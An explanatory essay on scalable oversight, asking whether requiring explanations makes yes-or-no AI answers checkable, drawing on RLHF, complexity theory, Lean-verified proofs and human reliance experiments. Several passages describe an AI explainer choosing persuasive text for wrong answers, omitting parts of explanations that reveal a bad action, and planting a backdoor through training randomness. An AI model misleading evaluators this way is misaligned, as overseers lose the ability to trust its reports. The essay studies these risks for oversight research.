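# Does requiring explanations make one-bit and short AI answers checkable by human evaluators?

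## What is the claim, and why is a one-bit answer hard to check?

People ask AI systems many questions that can be answered in a word, such as whether a statement is true, whether code is safe to run, or which of two drafts is better. A low-bandwidth answer is one that carries very little information, such as yes or no, a choice among options, or a single number. A yes or no carries at most one bit. The evaluator is the person who must decide whether the answer is right, or a weaker AI model standing in for that person. A bare "yes" gives the evaluator nothing to examine except the question, so checking it seems to require working out the answer again.

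The common reply is to require an explanation, a text that supports the answer, on the assumption that following an argument is easier than finding a conclusion. This is plausible for a geometry proof but less obviously right for a medical judgment or a verdict on ten thousand lines of code. It also doesn't address what happens when an argument is persuasive but wrong.

### Human judgment as a training signal

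Developers use human judgments to train AI systems as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with about 50,000 comparisons. Because these few judgments influence so much of the model's behavior, a mistaken one affects more than the answer being graded. Training moves the model toward whatever the evaluators approved, including their errors.

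Testing runs into the same difficulty wherever nobody has an answer key. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described two ways around it. Researchers can run the code or the experiment, or they can pay people with more expertise for better labels than the ordinary evaluators supply. But carrying out an agent's plan to learn whether it harms people could harm them, and for hard enough questions there is no better expert to hire. A year earlier, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview, he had said that RLHF will not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. Scalable oversight is the research program that responds to this problem, and Leike defined it in the interview as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

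Much of that program depends on the evaluation advantage, which is how much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce it. If people can judge work they could not have done, they can train systems that surpass them, at least for a while.

Leike's 2022 essay gives several arguments for the claim. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that a computer can check solutions to some problems quickly but cannot find them quickly. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning. Buyers can compare two smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing a worker than the worker spends working, and if the assessments were worthless, firms that skipped them would outcompete the others. Leike also estimates that a research paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet in an experiment at NeurIPS,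 a large machine-learning conference, separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees that overlook the same things can agree and both be wrong. Leike limited the inference to writing a paper that gets accepted.

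He also listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. And if a piece of code is too risky for the reviewer to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

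In the favorable cases, the evaluator has plenty to inspect, such as a worked solution, a scoreboard, a phone or a manuscript. In the exceptions, such as the nutritional supplements Leike mentions among consumer products, the evaluator can't see what matters. A buyer would need a laboratory to learn what is in a pill, and the market is full of poor products.

Researchers disagree about how far the advantage reaches. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since alignment research is their own field. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are the least optimistic of the three in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*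 (2026). They point to tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so approval is not evidence of correctness. Training on approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Why a bare "yes" has to be solved again

Suppose an evaluator working alone would answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *e*, and an AI system answers "yes" without an explanation. The evaluator checks this by working out their own answer and comparing the two. Because there are only two possible answers, a correct evaluator will agree with the system when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, while a mistaken evaluator will do the reverse. The evaluator therefore judges the system's answer correctly with probability *e*, the same as their probability of solving the question alone, regardless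 of how accurate the system is.

Conversely, anyone who could reliably judge a bare "yes" could answer the question by judging whether "yes" is correct. Judging a one-bit answer without an explanation is therefore no easier than answering the question.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general comparison between an idealized solver and an idealized checker. When a question has a single correct answer, a solver can check a proposed answer by solving the question once and seeing whether the answers match. A checker can solve the question by trying candidate answers until one passes, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Checking can be much easier than solving because it avoids this long search. A yes-or-no question has only two candidates, so there is no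 long search to avoid and checking loses that advantage.

Adding a few more answer options helps only a little. Suppose there are four options, the system is right nine times in ten, and the evaluator is right seven times in ten. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, the evaluator judges 72% of answers correctly, compared with 70% when there are two options. The gain comes from cases where both are wrong but choose different options, so the evaluator correctly rejects the system's answer.

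Trusting a system's track record is different from checking its answers. If the system has been right on 90% of past questions, an evaluator who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time and will do better than one who tries to judge each answer. But the first evaluator would have accepted any answer, so their verdicts can't identify the one in ten that is wrong. Used as a training signal, those verdicts reward wrong answers as much as right ones. The 90% figure was also presumably measured on questions that somebody could check by other means, and those may be easier.

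Measurements on language models fit the derivation reasonably well. Chandak and colleagues tested models of several sizes on a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark spanning many subjects. The models were about as accurate at marking proposed final answers true or false as they were at producing answers themselves, and the smaller models were worse at marking. To be scored as accurate, a model had to mark the correct option true and every other option false. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, where there is work to inspect. Three models checked their own solutions, and their judgments were compared with those of human annotators. Each model judged steps correctly at a higher rate than it had written correct steps. A model that passed every step would have scored exactly the rate at which it wrote correct ones, so the higher scores reflect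 more than trust in a track record. The two studies used different models and problems, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that researchers use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for two different things, the computational asymmetry behind P and NP and the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. People who cannot recall a name may well recognize it in a list. Evaluators could in principle check some short answers this way, because a name works as a cue. A "yes" adds no cue beyond those already in the question, so recognition doesn't help them check it.

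Being short does not make an answer hard to check. Take the question whether 8,051 is prime. An evaluator who receives the answer "8,051 is not prime" and knows no tricks has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and reaches a divisor at the twenty-third prime, 83. An evaluator who receives "83 divides 8,051" needs only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The second answer is two characters shorter than the first, and its content is a single number, so it is also a low-bandwidth answer. It is easy to check because it includes the divisor that the first evaluator had to search for. A page of true remarks about how primes become rarer among larger numbers would be far longer, but the evaluator would still have to do the same twenty-three divisions.

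### Asking for the reasons

The proposed fix is to ask the model for the "83" as well as the "no". Leike described a version of this in his 2024 talk. He framed oversight as a binary classification problem where nobody has the true labels, such as deciding whether a statement is true, which of two responses is better, or whether a human came to harm somewhere in a long record of an agent's actions. He said developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but that this will eventually stop working. One line of work he described, checkability training, asks the model to "just explain to us what the label should be", in the hope that people will then label more accurately. This training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Leike was discussing supervision without labels in general and made no specific claim about one-bit answers.

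The underlying idea is older. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote about it as informed oversight. He worried that the process behind a decision can hold information about the decision's quality, so an overseer who sees only the result may reward something bad. In his example, whether a painting is original depends on which other works the painter drew on, and the canvas alone may not reveal that. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, restates one remedy that Christiano raised, in which the agent is trained to produce both an action and an explanation. Its reward is the overseer's opinion of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is.

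Saunders also notes that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action, so the two parts of the reward conflict. An agent that has done something slightly bad benefits from leaving out the part of the explanation that reveals it. When a reader suggested that the agent simply attach its rationale as a hint, Christiano answered that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why the action is *bad*, and the agent proposing the action has no reason to supply one. He added that agents may know things from regularities across their training data that no hint can convey.

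### Can the evaluator send it back?

Christiano nonetheless defends the evaluation advantage, and his main opponent on this point has been John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher. They argued about it in 2022 in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposed building an AI system just good enough to help with alignment research. Wentworth objected that selecting for proposals that look good to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that, of all possible ten-page documents, exponentially fewer would both look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer and be good than would only need to look good, because being good is an additional complicated condition.

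Christiano replied that the argument applies just as easily to human authors, and would imply that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought that was partly true, and expected to get better estimates by imagining the work delegated to sociopathic humans than by counting documents. He said fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but expected good work to become easier fairly quickly as the evaluation gets longer and equally well-informed critics point out holes. In the same thread, Leike doubted that people could tell good proposals from bad ones unaided, but hoped they could with AI assistance.

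The counting argument seems too crude, because real authors do not draw documents at random. But Wentworth's starting point does not depend on that argument. If training rewards a system for winning approval, that approval gradually stops being evidence that its answers are good.

In a later exchange, Wentworth objected to the appeal to P and NP. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the usual belief about P and NP is only that checking is easier than finding *among problems where checking is easy*. Outside that class, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

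Christiano answered that an evaluator does not have to accept arbitrary programs. An evaluator who asks for a program that halts, but can't tell whether the one they receive does, can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another participant turned this into a rule that whoever claims a program halts must provide a proof, and the checker may reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Checking is therefore easy by construction.

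This is the most defensible form of the claim about explanations, but the rule has a drawback that Christiano himself had described. He imagined an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Approving the design would mean trusting the AI blindly, but a policy of refusing such proposals would rule out many things the AI could have done.

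Rejecting answers that the evaluator can't understand is a bigger problem for yes-or-no questions. Someone who wants *some* program that halts can reject a confusing one and get another, because many programs would do. But if they want to know whether *this* program halts, there is only one right answer, and only the argument for it can vary. If the evaluator can't understand any version of that argument, rejecting it leaves the question unresolved.

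### A test for explanations

Two terms from the theory of proofs, completeness and soundness, distinguish the ways explanations can fail. A method is complete if right answers come with explanations that the evaluator accepts, and sound if the evaluator rejects wrong answers whatever explanation comes with them. Sending back everything obscure protects soundness but gives up completeness, while accepting every fluent paragraph does the reverse.

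With people in place of ideal checkers, both become matters of degree. Let *c* be the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers and *s* the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the value of an acceptance:

odds that an accepted answer is right = (odds before checking) × *c*/*s*

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 before checking. Its explanations persuade the evaluator to accept 95% of the right answers (*c* = 0.95) and 60% of the wrong ones (*s* = 0.60). The evaluator therefore accepts 855 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which raises the odds for an accepted answer to 14.25 to 1. An accepted answer is right about 93% of the time, up from 90% before checking. Of the 85 rejected answers, 45 were right.

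That is a small gain from reading 1,000 explanations, and an evaluator can get a higher ratio without them. Suppose an evaluator ignores the explanations and solves each question alone, with *e* = 0.7, and does equally well on questions that the system got right and on those it got wrong. This evaluator accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, compared with about 1.6 with the explanations, and an accepted answer is right 95% of the time. The evaluator rejects many more right answers, but acceptance is stronger evidence that an answer is right. A high acceptance rate for right answers therefore shows very little by itself. Explanations that raise both *c* and *s* can leave the evaluator more comfortable but less well informed. In the limiting case, the evaluator accepts everything because of the system's track record, so *c* = *s* = 1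 and the ratio is 1.

The value of *s* depends on who writes the explanations, so the claim that explanations make short answers checkable is three claims of different strength. The weakest is about an honest explainer, one that tries to answer correctly and gives its actual reasons. Its wrong answers come from mistakes, which have a fair chance of appearing in the explanation, as a false division would in the 8,051 example.

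A stronger claim is that explanations help on average, meaning that across the answers a given model produces, evaluators who read its explanations judge better than evaluators who don't. An experiment can establish this for one model, one kind of question and one group of readers, but it may have to be repeated when the model changes. Most of the everyday examples on Leike's list support a claim of about this strength, because most people who make phones or write conference papers aren't putting their full effort into deceiving buyers or reviewers.

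The strongest claim is that explanations work even when the explainer chooses, for any answer, right or wrong, the text most likely to be accepted. Soundness as defined above requires this, because it covers every explanation that could accompany a wrong answer, not just the typical one. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about training on approval, ordinary feedback moves a model some way toward this behavior without anyone intending it. If such an explainer raised *s* in the example from 0.60 to 0.95 and *c* stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 1, and an evaluator who had read all 1,000 explanations would know no more about any accepted answer than the track record had already shown.

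## Which yes-or-no answers have a short justification that a limited checker can verify?

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems, has a precise version of this question. It concerns decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about any input of a given kind, such as "is this number prime?" Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work grows as the inputs get longer.

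The class P contains the decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches takes longer than polynomial time, because there are 2^*n* settings and each extra switch doubles the work.

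NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, which are pieces of evidence that let a limited checker confirm the answer with certainty. The checker must run in polynomial time, accept some certificate of polynomial length whenever the right answer is "yes", and accept nothing whenever it is "no". Completeness and soundness are therefore perfect (*c* = 1 and *s* = 0), so the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the answerer's motives.

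The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the short certificates are for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Problems in P belong to both NP and coNP, because the checker can solve them without a certificate.

Whether P equals NP remains open. If they were equal, a computer could find certificates in polynomial time, not just check them, and these problems would offer no evaluation advantage in the theorists' sense. Even a proof of equality might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin (2026) noted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The question looks less remote than it did a year ago because on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers have seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been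 drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### When only "yes" has a certificate

The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability. The input is a formula built from variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. For example:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and the answer is "yes" if some setting of the variables makes every clause true. An answerer who claims "yes" can supply the setting x true, y false, z true. The checker goes through the clauses one at a time and finds that x makes the first one true, z the second, and "not y" the third. For a formula with 300 variables, the certificate is a list of 300 trues and falses. Without it, a search might have to go through 2^300 settings, about 2 × 10^90.

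An answerer who says "no" is claiming that every one of those settings breaks at least one clause. This is easy to show for some formulas, such as one that contains both "x" and "not x" as separate clauses. But no known method gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and none exists if NP differs from coNP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into it, so short proofs of unsatisfiability would give short proofs for the "no" answers to every NP problem. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

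Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found an example of this difference in 2016. They asked whether one can color the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all get the same color. The answer is yes for *n* = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colors proves it. But the answer is no for *n* = 7,825, and their software's proof took up about 200 terabytes. A much shorter proof may exist, but there is no general reason to expect one.

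So an evaluator can sometimes check a "yes" but not a "no" to the same question. Requiring a satisfying assignment with every "yes" protects the evaluator against a false "yes", but not against a false "no" from a system that failed to find an assignment or withheld one it found.

The encrypted dog picture from *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is hard to recognize only for an evaluator who lacks the key. If the sender includes the key, the evaluator can decrypt the data and see the dog. The key is therefore a certificate for a "yes", provided that it is much shorter than the picture, because a long enough key can turn any data into any picture. A "no" would mean that no possible key yields a dog, and there is no known short way to show that.

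### A certificate that 97 is prime

"Prime" and "not prime" both have short certificates, but only the one for "not prime" is obvious. A factor certifies that a number is not prime, as 83 did for 8,051. If the answerer claims that 97 is prime because it tried every possible divisor and none worked, the evaluator would have to redo that work to check the claim.

Vaughan Pratt found something better in 1975. His certificates use arithmetic modulo the number in question, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The certificate for 97 consists of the base 5 and the factorization 96 = 2^5 × 3. The checker confirms that, modulo 97,

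5^96 = 1, 5^48 = −1 and 5^32 = 35.

Repeated squaring keeps the work small. Modulo 97, 5^2 is 25, 5^4 is 43, 5^8 is 6, 5^16 is 36, 5^32 is 35 and 5^64 is 61. Then 5^48 is 35 × 36 = 1,260, which is one less than 13 × 97, and 5^96 is 61 × 35 = 2,135, which is one more than 22 × 97.

To see why this proves that 97 is prime, let *k* be the smallest positive exponent for which 5^*k* = 1. The powers of 5 repeat every *k* steps, so 5^96 = 1 implies that *k* divides 96. If *k* were smaller than 96, it would lack at least one of 96's factors of 2 or its factor of 3, so it would divide 96/2 = 48 or 96/3 = 32. Then 5^48 or 5^32 would equal 1, and neither does. So *k* is 96, and the first 96 powers of 5 leave 96 different remainders. None of these shares a factor greater than 1 with 97, because that factor would remain after every further multiplication and the powers could never return to 1. There are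 only 96 nonzero remainders, so these are all the numbers from 1 to 96. Since none of them shares a factor greater than 1 with 97, 97 is prime.

The argument depends on the *prime* factors of 96, so the checker has to know that 2 and 3 are prime. For bigger numbers, the factors need certificates of their own, and so do the primes used in those certificates, but the whole collection stays short, at roughly *b*² bits for a number of *b* bits.

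An evaluator who skips this step can be fooled by a false proof. Suppose someone claims that 91 is prime and offers the base 3 and the factorization 90 = 2 × 45. Modulo 91, 3^90 is 1, 3^45 is 27 and 3^2 is 9, so every power comes out as the test requires. But 91 is 7 × 13, and the proof fails because it treats 45 as a prime.

Primality thus belongs to both NP and coNP. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that it also belongs to P, so an evaluator with a computer doesn't need a certificate. A better example of a one-bit answer that needs support is whether a large number *N* has a divisor between 2 and some smaller number *k*. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to answer this when *N* has many hundreds of digits. But the full list of *N*'s prime factors, with a Pratt certificate for each, is enough to verify either a yes or a no. The checker multiplies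 the factors to recover *N* and checks whether the smallest is at most *k*. This is about the best case for an evaluator of short answers, and researchers know of fairly few natural problems like it.

### Existing, finding and checking

"Has a checkable justification" may mean that a certificate exists, that the answerer can find it, or that the evaluator can check it. If a problem is in NP, every correct "yes" answer has a certificate and, by a generous standard, the evaluator can check it, but there is no guarantee that anyone can find it.

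A system can give the correct yes-or-no answer without having a certificate for it. In experiments on random formulas with three variables in every clause, nearly all large formulas with fewer than about four clauses per variable are satisfiable. A system that only counted clauses would correctly answer "yes" to these almost every time. It would have no satisfying assignment to show, so an evaluator who required one would reject correct answers.

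The standard for checking is generous because it assumes that a computer does the checking. A computer can test an assignment against a million clauses in a moment. A person who spent three seconds on each clause would need about five months of full-time work and would presumably make mistakes.

Sometimes the evaluator can assemble the missing certificate from more short answers, a method theorists call a search-to-decision reduction. Suppose a system answers every satisfiability question correctly, but only with "yes" or "no". The evaluator asks about the three-clause formula above and gets "yes". Setting x to true leaves "z and (not y or not z)". The system answers that this is satisfiable too, so the evaluator keeps x true. Setting y to true as well leaves "z and not z". The system answers "no", so y must be false. A last question confirms that z can be true. The evaluator now has a complete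 assignment and can check it against the original clauses without relying further on the system. A formula with *n* variables takes at most *n* + 1 questions.

An unreliable system cannot make the evaluator accept a false "yes", because a bad assignment fails the final check. But unreliability reduces completeness, meaning that some correct "yes" answers will go unverified. If a system is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all 301 questions about a 300-variable formula correctly only about 5% of the time. An attempt can still succeed despite an error, since a formula may have many satisfying assignments, but a failed attempt leaves the evaluator unsure whether the original "yes" or a later answer was wrong.

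Fixing a variable works because it produces a smaller question of the same kind. Questions about divisors can be reduced in a similar way. An evaluator could find 83, a divisor of 8,051, with seven answers by asking whether the lower half of a range contains a divisor and then repeatedly halving the range. Where such a reduction exists, the evaluator can ask for more yes-or-no answers instead of an explanation in words.

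But not all correct yes-or-no answers are useful in this way. Answers to "is this number prime?" apparently don't help find factors, since anyone with a computer can already generate as many such answers as they like, and factoring large numbers is still hard. The method also doesn't help the evaluator when the system's first answer about a formula is "no".

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof is the strongest case because it covers a huge range of questions. If the answer to "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* lines?" is "yes", the proof is a natural certificate. If the statement is false, there may be a proof of its negation, so "true" and "false" can both be checkable. However, Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from given axioms, and the shortest proof of a simple statement can be enormous.

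Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a few axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled on the day of release, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written checker accepted the whole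 proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Their precautions show what checking a proof has to include. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that affected soundness, so the communities also used other checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. They ran the checks on an inert export so that any malicious code in the source files could not interfere. They also used two separate tools to compare the theorem Alpöge had proved with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's expert-vetted library.

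Comparing the statements matters because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive integers, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false.

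That mistake is harmless, since the kernel will reject any proof of the statement. Adding a condition that no numbers can meet is worse, because the theorem becomes trivially true and the kernel will accept a short proof that does not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

OpenAI produced a formal proof that a quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind nuclear forces, exists. In a statement on their review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The review committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

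Longer formal statements leave more for humans to judge. *On mass-produced math* (2026), by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, describes a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs far more. According to Xena, the definitions that matter in one recent formal version run to about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the statement was right was the existence of a proof. This is reasonable evidence, though not a certificate, because a garbled definition would usually make such an intricate theorem false.

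Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof, so it doesn't verify the written argument. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether a program halts. These problems matter less to an evaluator who wants only the bit, because if the formal statement is the right one and the formal proof is valid, the answer is right even if the accompanying text is nonsense. But an evaluator can't rely on that text to learn why the answer is right.

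### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which every variable takes one of *k* colors and each constraint links two variables so that the color of one determines the color of the other. If some coloring meets all the constraints, it is easy to find one by picking a color for one variable, following the consequences, and trying another color if they clash. The conjecture says that the problem becomes hard when a few constraints have to fail. For any positive ε and δ, however small, there is a number of colors for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles where some coloring meets at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no coloring meets more than a fraction δ. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better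 than one of the main approximation methods.

OpenAI proved the conjecture and released the proof, with a Lean certificate, on October 6, 2026, in a collection of 722 papers on 372 open problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs in the collection. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, told him that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. She said it included irrelevant citations and appealed to earlier work without explaining why that work applied. The proof rests on a strange recursive code unlike the ones researchers had been using. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the claims together from all over the paper.

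OpenAI supplied both an explanation and a certificate. An expert who knew the problem as well as anyone got little from the explanation, and confidence in the result came from the certificate.

That confidence still depends on the formal statements matching the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the collection. In November Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining statements to fail the tests, but nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

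### Knowing that it is true

Mathematicians had already complained that true-or-false verdicts are not what they want. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warned that producing "true/false" statements faster and faster could destroy fertile ground. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, makes a similar point in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The Institute calls the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, and adds that getting from formal verification to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

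DeMillo and Lipton go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), describing OpenAI's collection as industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it as a community. They now argue that the collection uses up the limited attention this process depends on. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argued that standards of proof and understanding have always shifted, and that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one of them to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups.

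Most of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, and a certificate can settle the bit whichever side is right. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises one complaint that does bear on checking. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He has a point, since few people who accept the Riemann proof have run a checker, and nobody has followed all 17 million lines. But the authority belongs to tools that the answerer doesn't control and that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun, so trusting it is much less risky than trusting an AI system's own account of why it is right.

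Using a formal proof also requires someone who understands the question well enough to recognize it in code. The Yang–Mills committee could do this. An evaluator who couldn't would have a valid proof but wouldn't know what it proved.

### Human checkers and ordinary questions

Unlike the checker in the definition of NP, people make mistakes. Suppose a person reads proofs of 1,000 lines and rejects any proof in which they object to a line. They wrongly object to one sound line in 1,000 and overlook one false line in ten. They will accept only about 37% of correct proofs and about 4% of wrong proofs that contain a single false line. The ratio *c*/*s* is about 10, which is useful, but the reader rejects most correct proofs. Now suppose the answerer can put the false line where this reader overlooks it nine times in ten. The ratio drops to about 1.1, so an acceptance is almost no evidence that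 the proof is correct. Machine checking removes this weakness for formal proofs, but it remains for ordinary written arguments.

Most questions that people ask AI systems have no formal certificate. If a system forecasts that a company will default within two years, it may have good reasons, but nothing it writes today can guarantee that the forecast is right. A doctor who asks whether a patient's chest pain needs urgent treatment can check the test results the system cites but may still disagree with it about what they imply, because there are no agreed rules for which steps from results to treatment are valid.

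As with satisfiability, one answer to whether a plan is safe is easier to justify than the other. An evaluator can establish "no" by finding one specific way the plan could go wrong. Justifying "yes" requires ruling out every way, and nobody has a complete list of them, whereas a formula states all its clauses. Engineers can sometimes prove that software meets a written specification, but the specification may not include everything that could hurt someone. Theorists have shown that an evaluator who questions the answerer, or hears from an opponent, can check far more than NP allows, but those theorems also require a precisely stated problem.

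Parts of a practical answer may still be checkable in the strict sense. An evaluator can redo a sum, look up a quotation, or run a program on an input that supposedly crashes it. The other steps in the explanation are judgments, such as how much weight a symptom deserves or how similar two companies are. The evaluator has to assess those unaided, and complexity theory doesn't cover how well people do that.

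## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

We need experiments to find out how well people assess the parts of an explanation that no fixed rule settles. In the usual design, an AI system proposes an answer, people decide whether to accept it, and some of them also read an explanation. Nobody trained the AI systems in the experiments below to get people to accept wrong answers. The results are therefore evidence about whether explanations help on average, but they can't settle whether explanations help when the explainer is trying to be believed.

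Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because people can raise it just by agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong answer over-reliance, and rejecting its right answer under-reliance. The test is again whether explanations raise *c*, the acceptance rate for right answers, relative to *s*, the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers alike

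Much of the early evidence for explanations doesn't separate the two rates. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that in almost all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people alone classified hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. With the AI's help they reached 75%, but the AI alone scored 87%. They would have scored higher by always following the AI, so any text that made them follow it more often would have looked helpful.

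Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlighted phrases. Those for logic questions were one- or two-sentence arguments that a researcher had condensed from a test-preparation book or, for wrong options, made up in the same style.

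On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases supporting the recommendation. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

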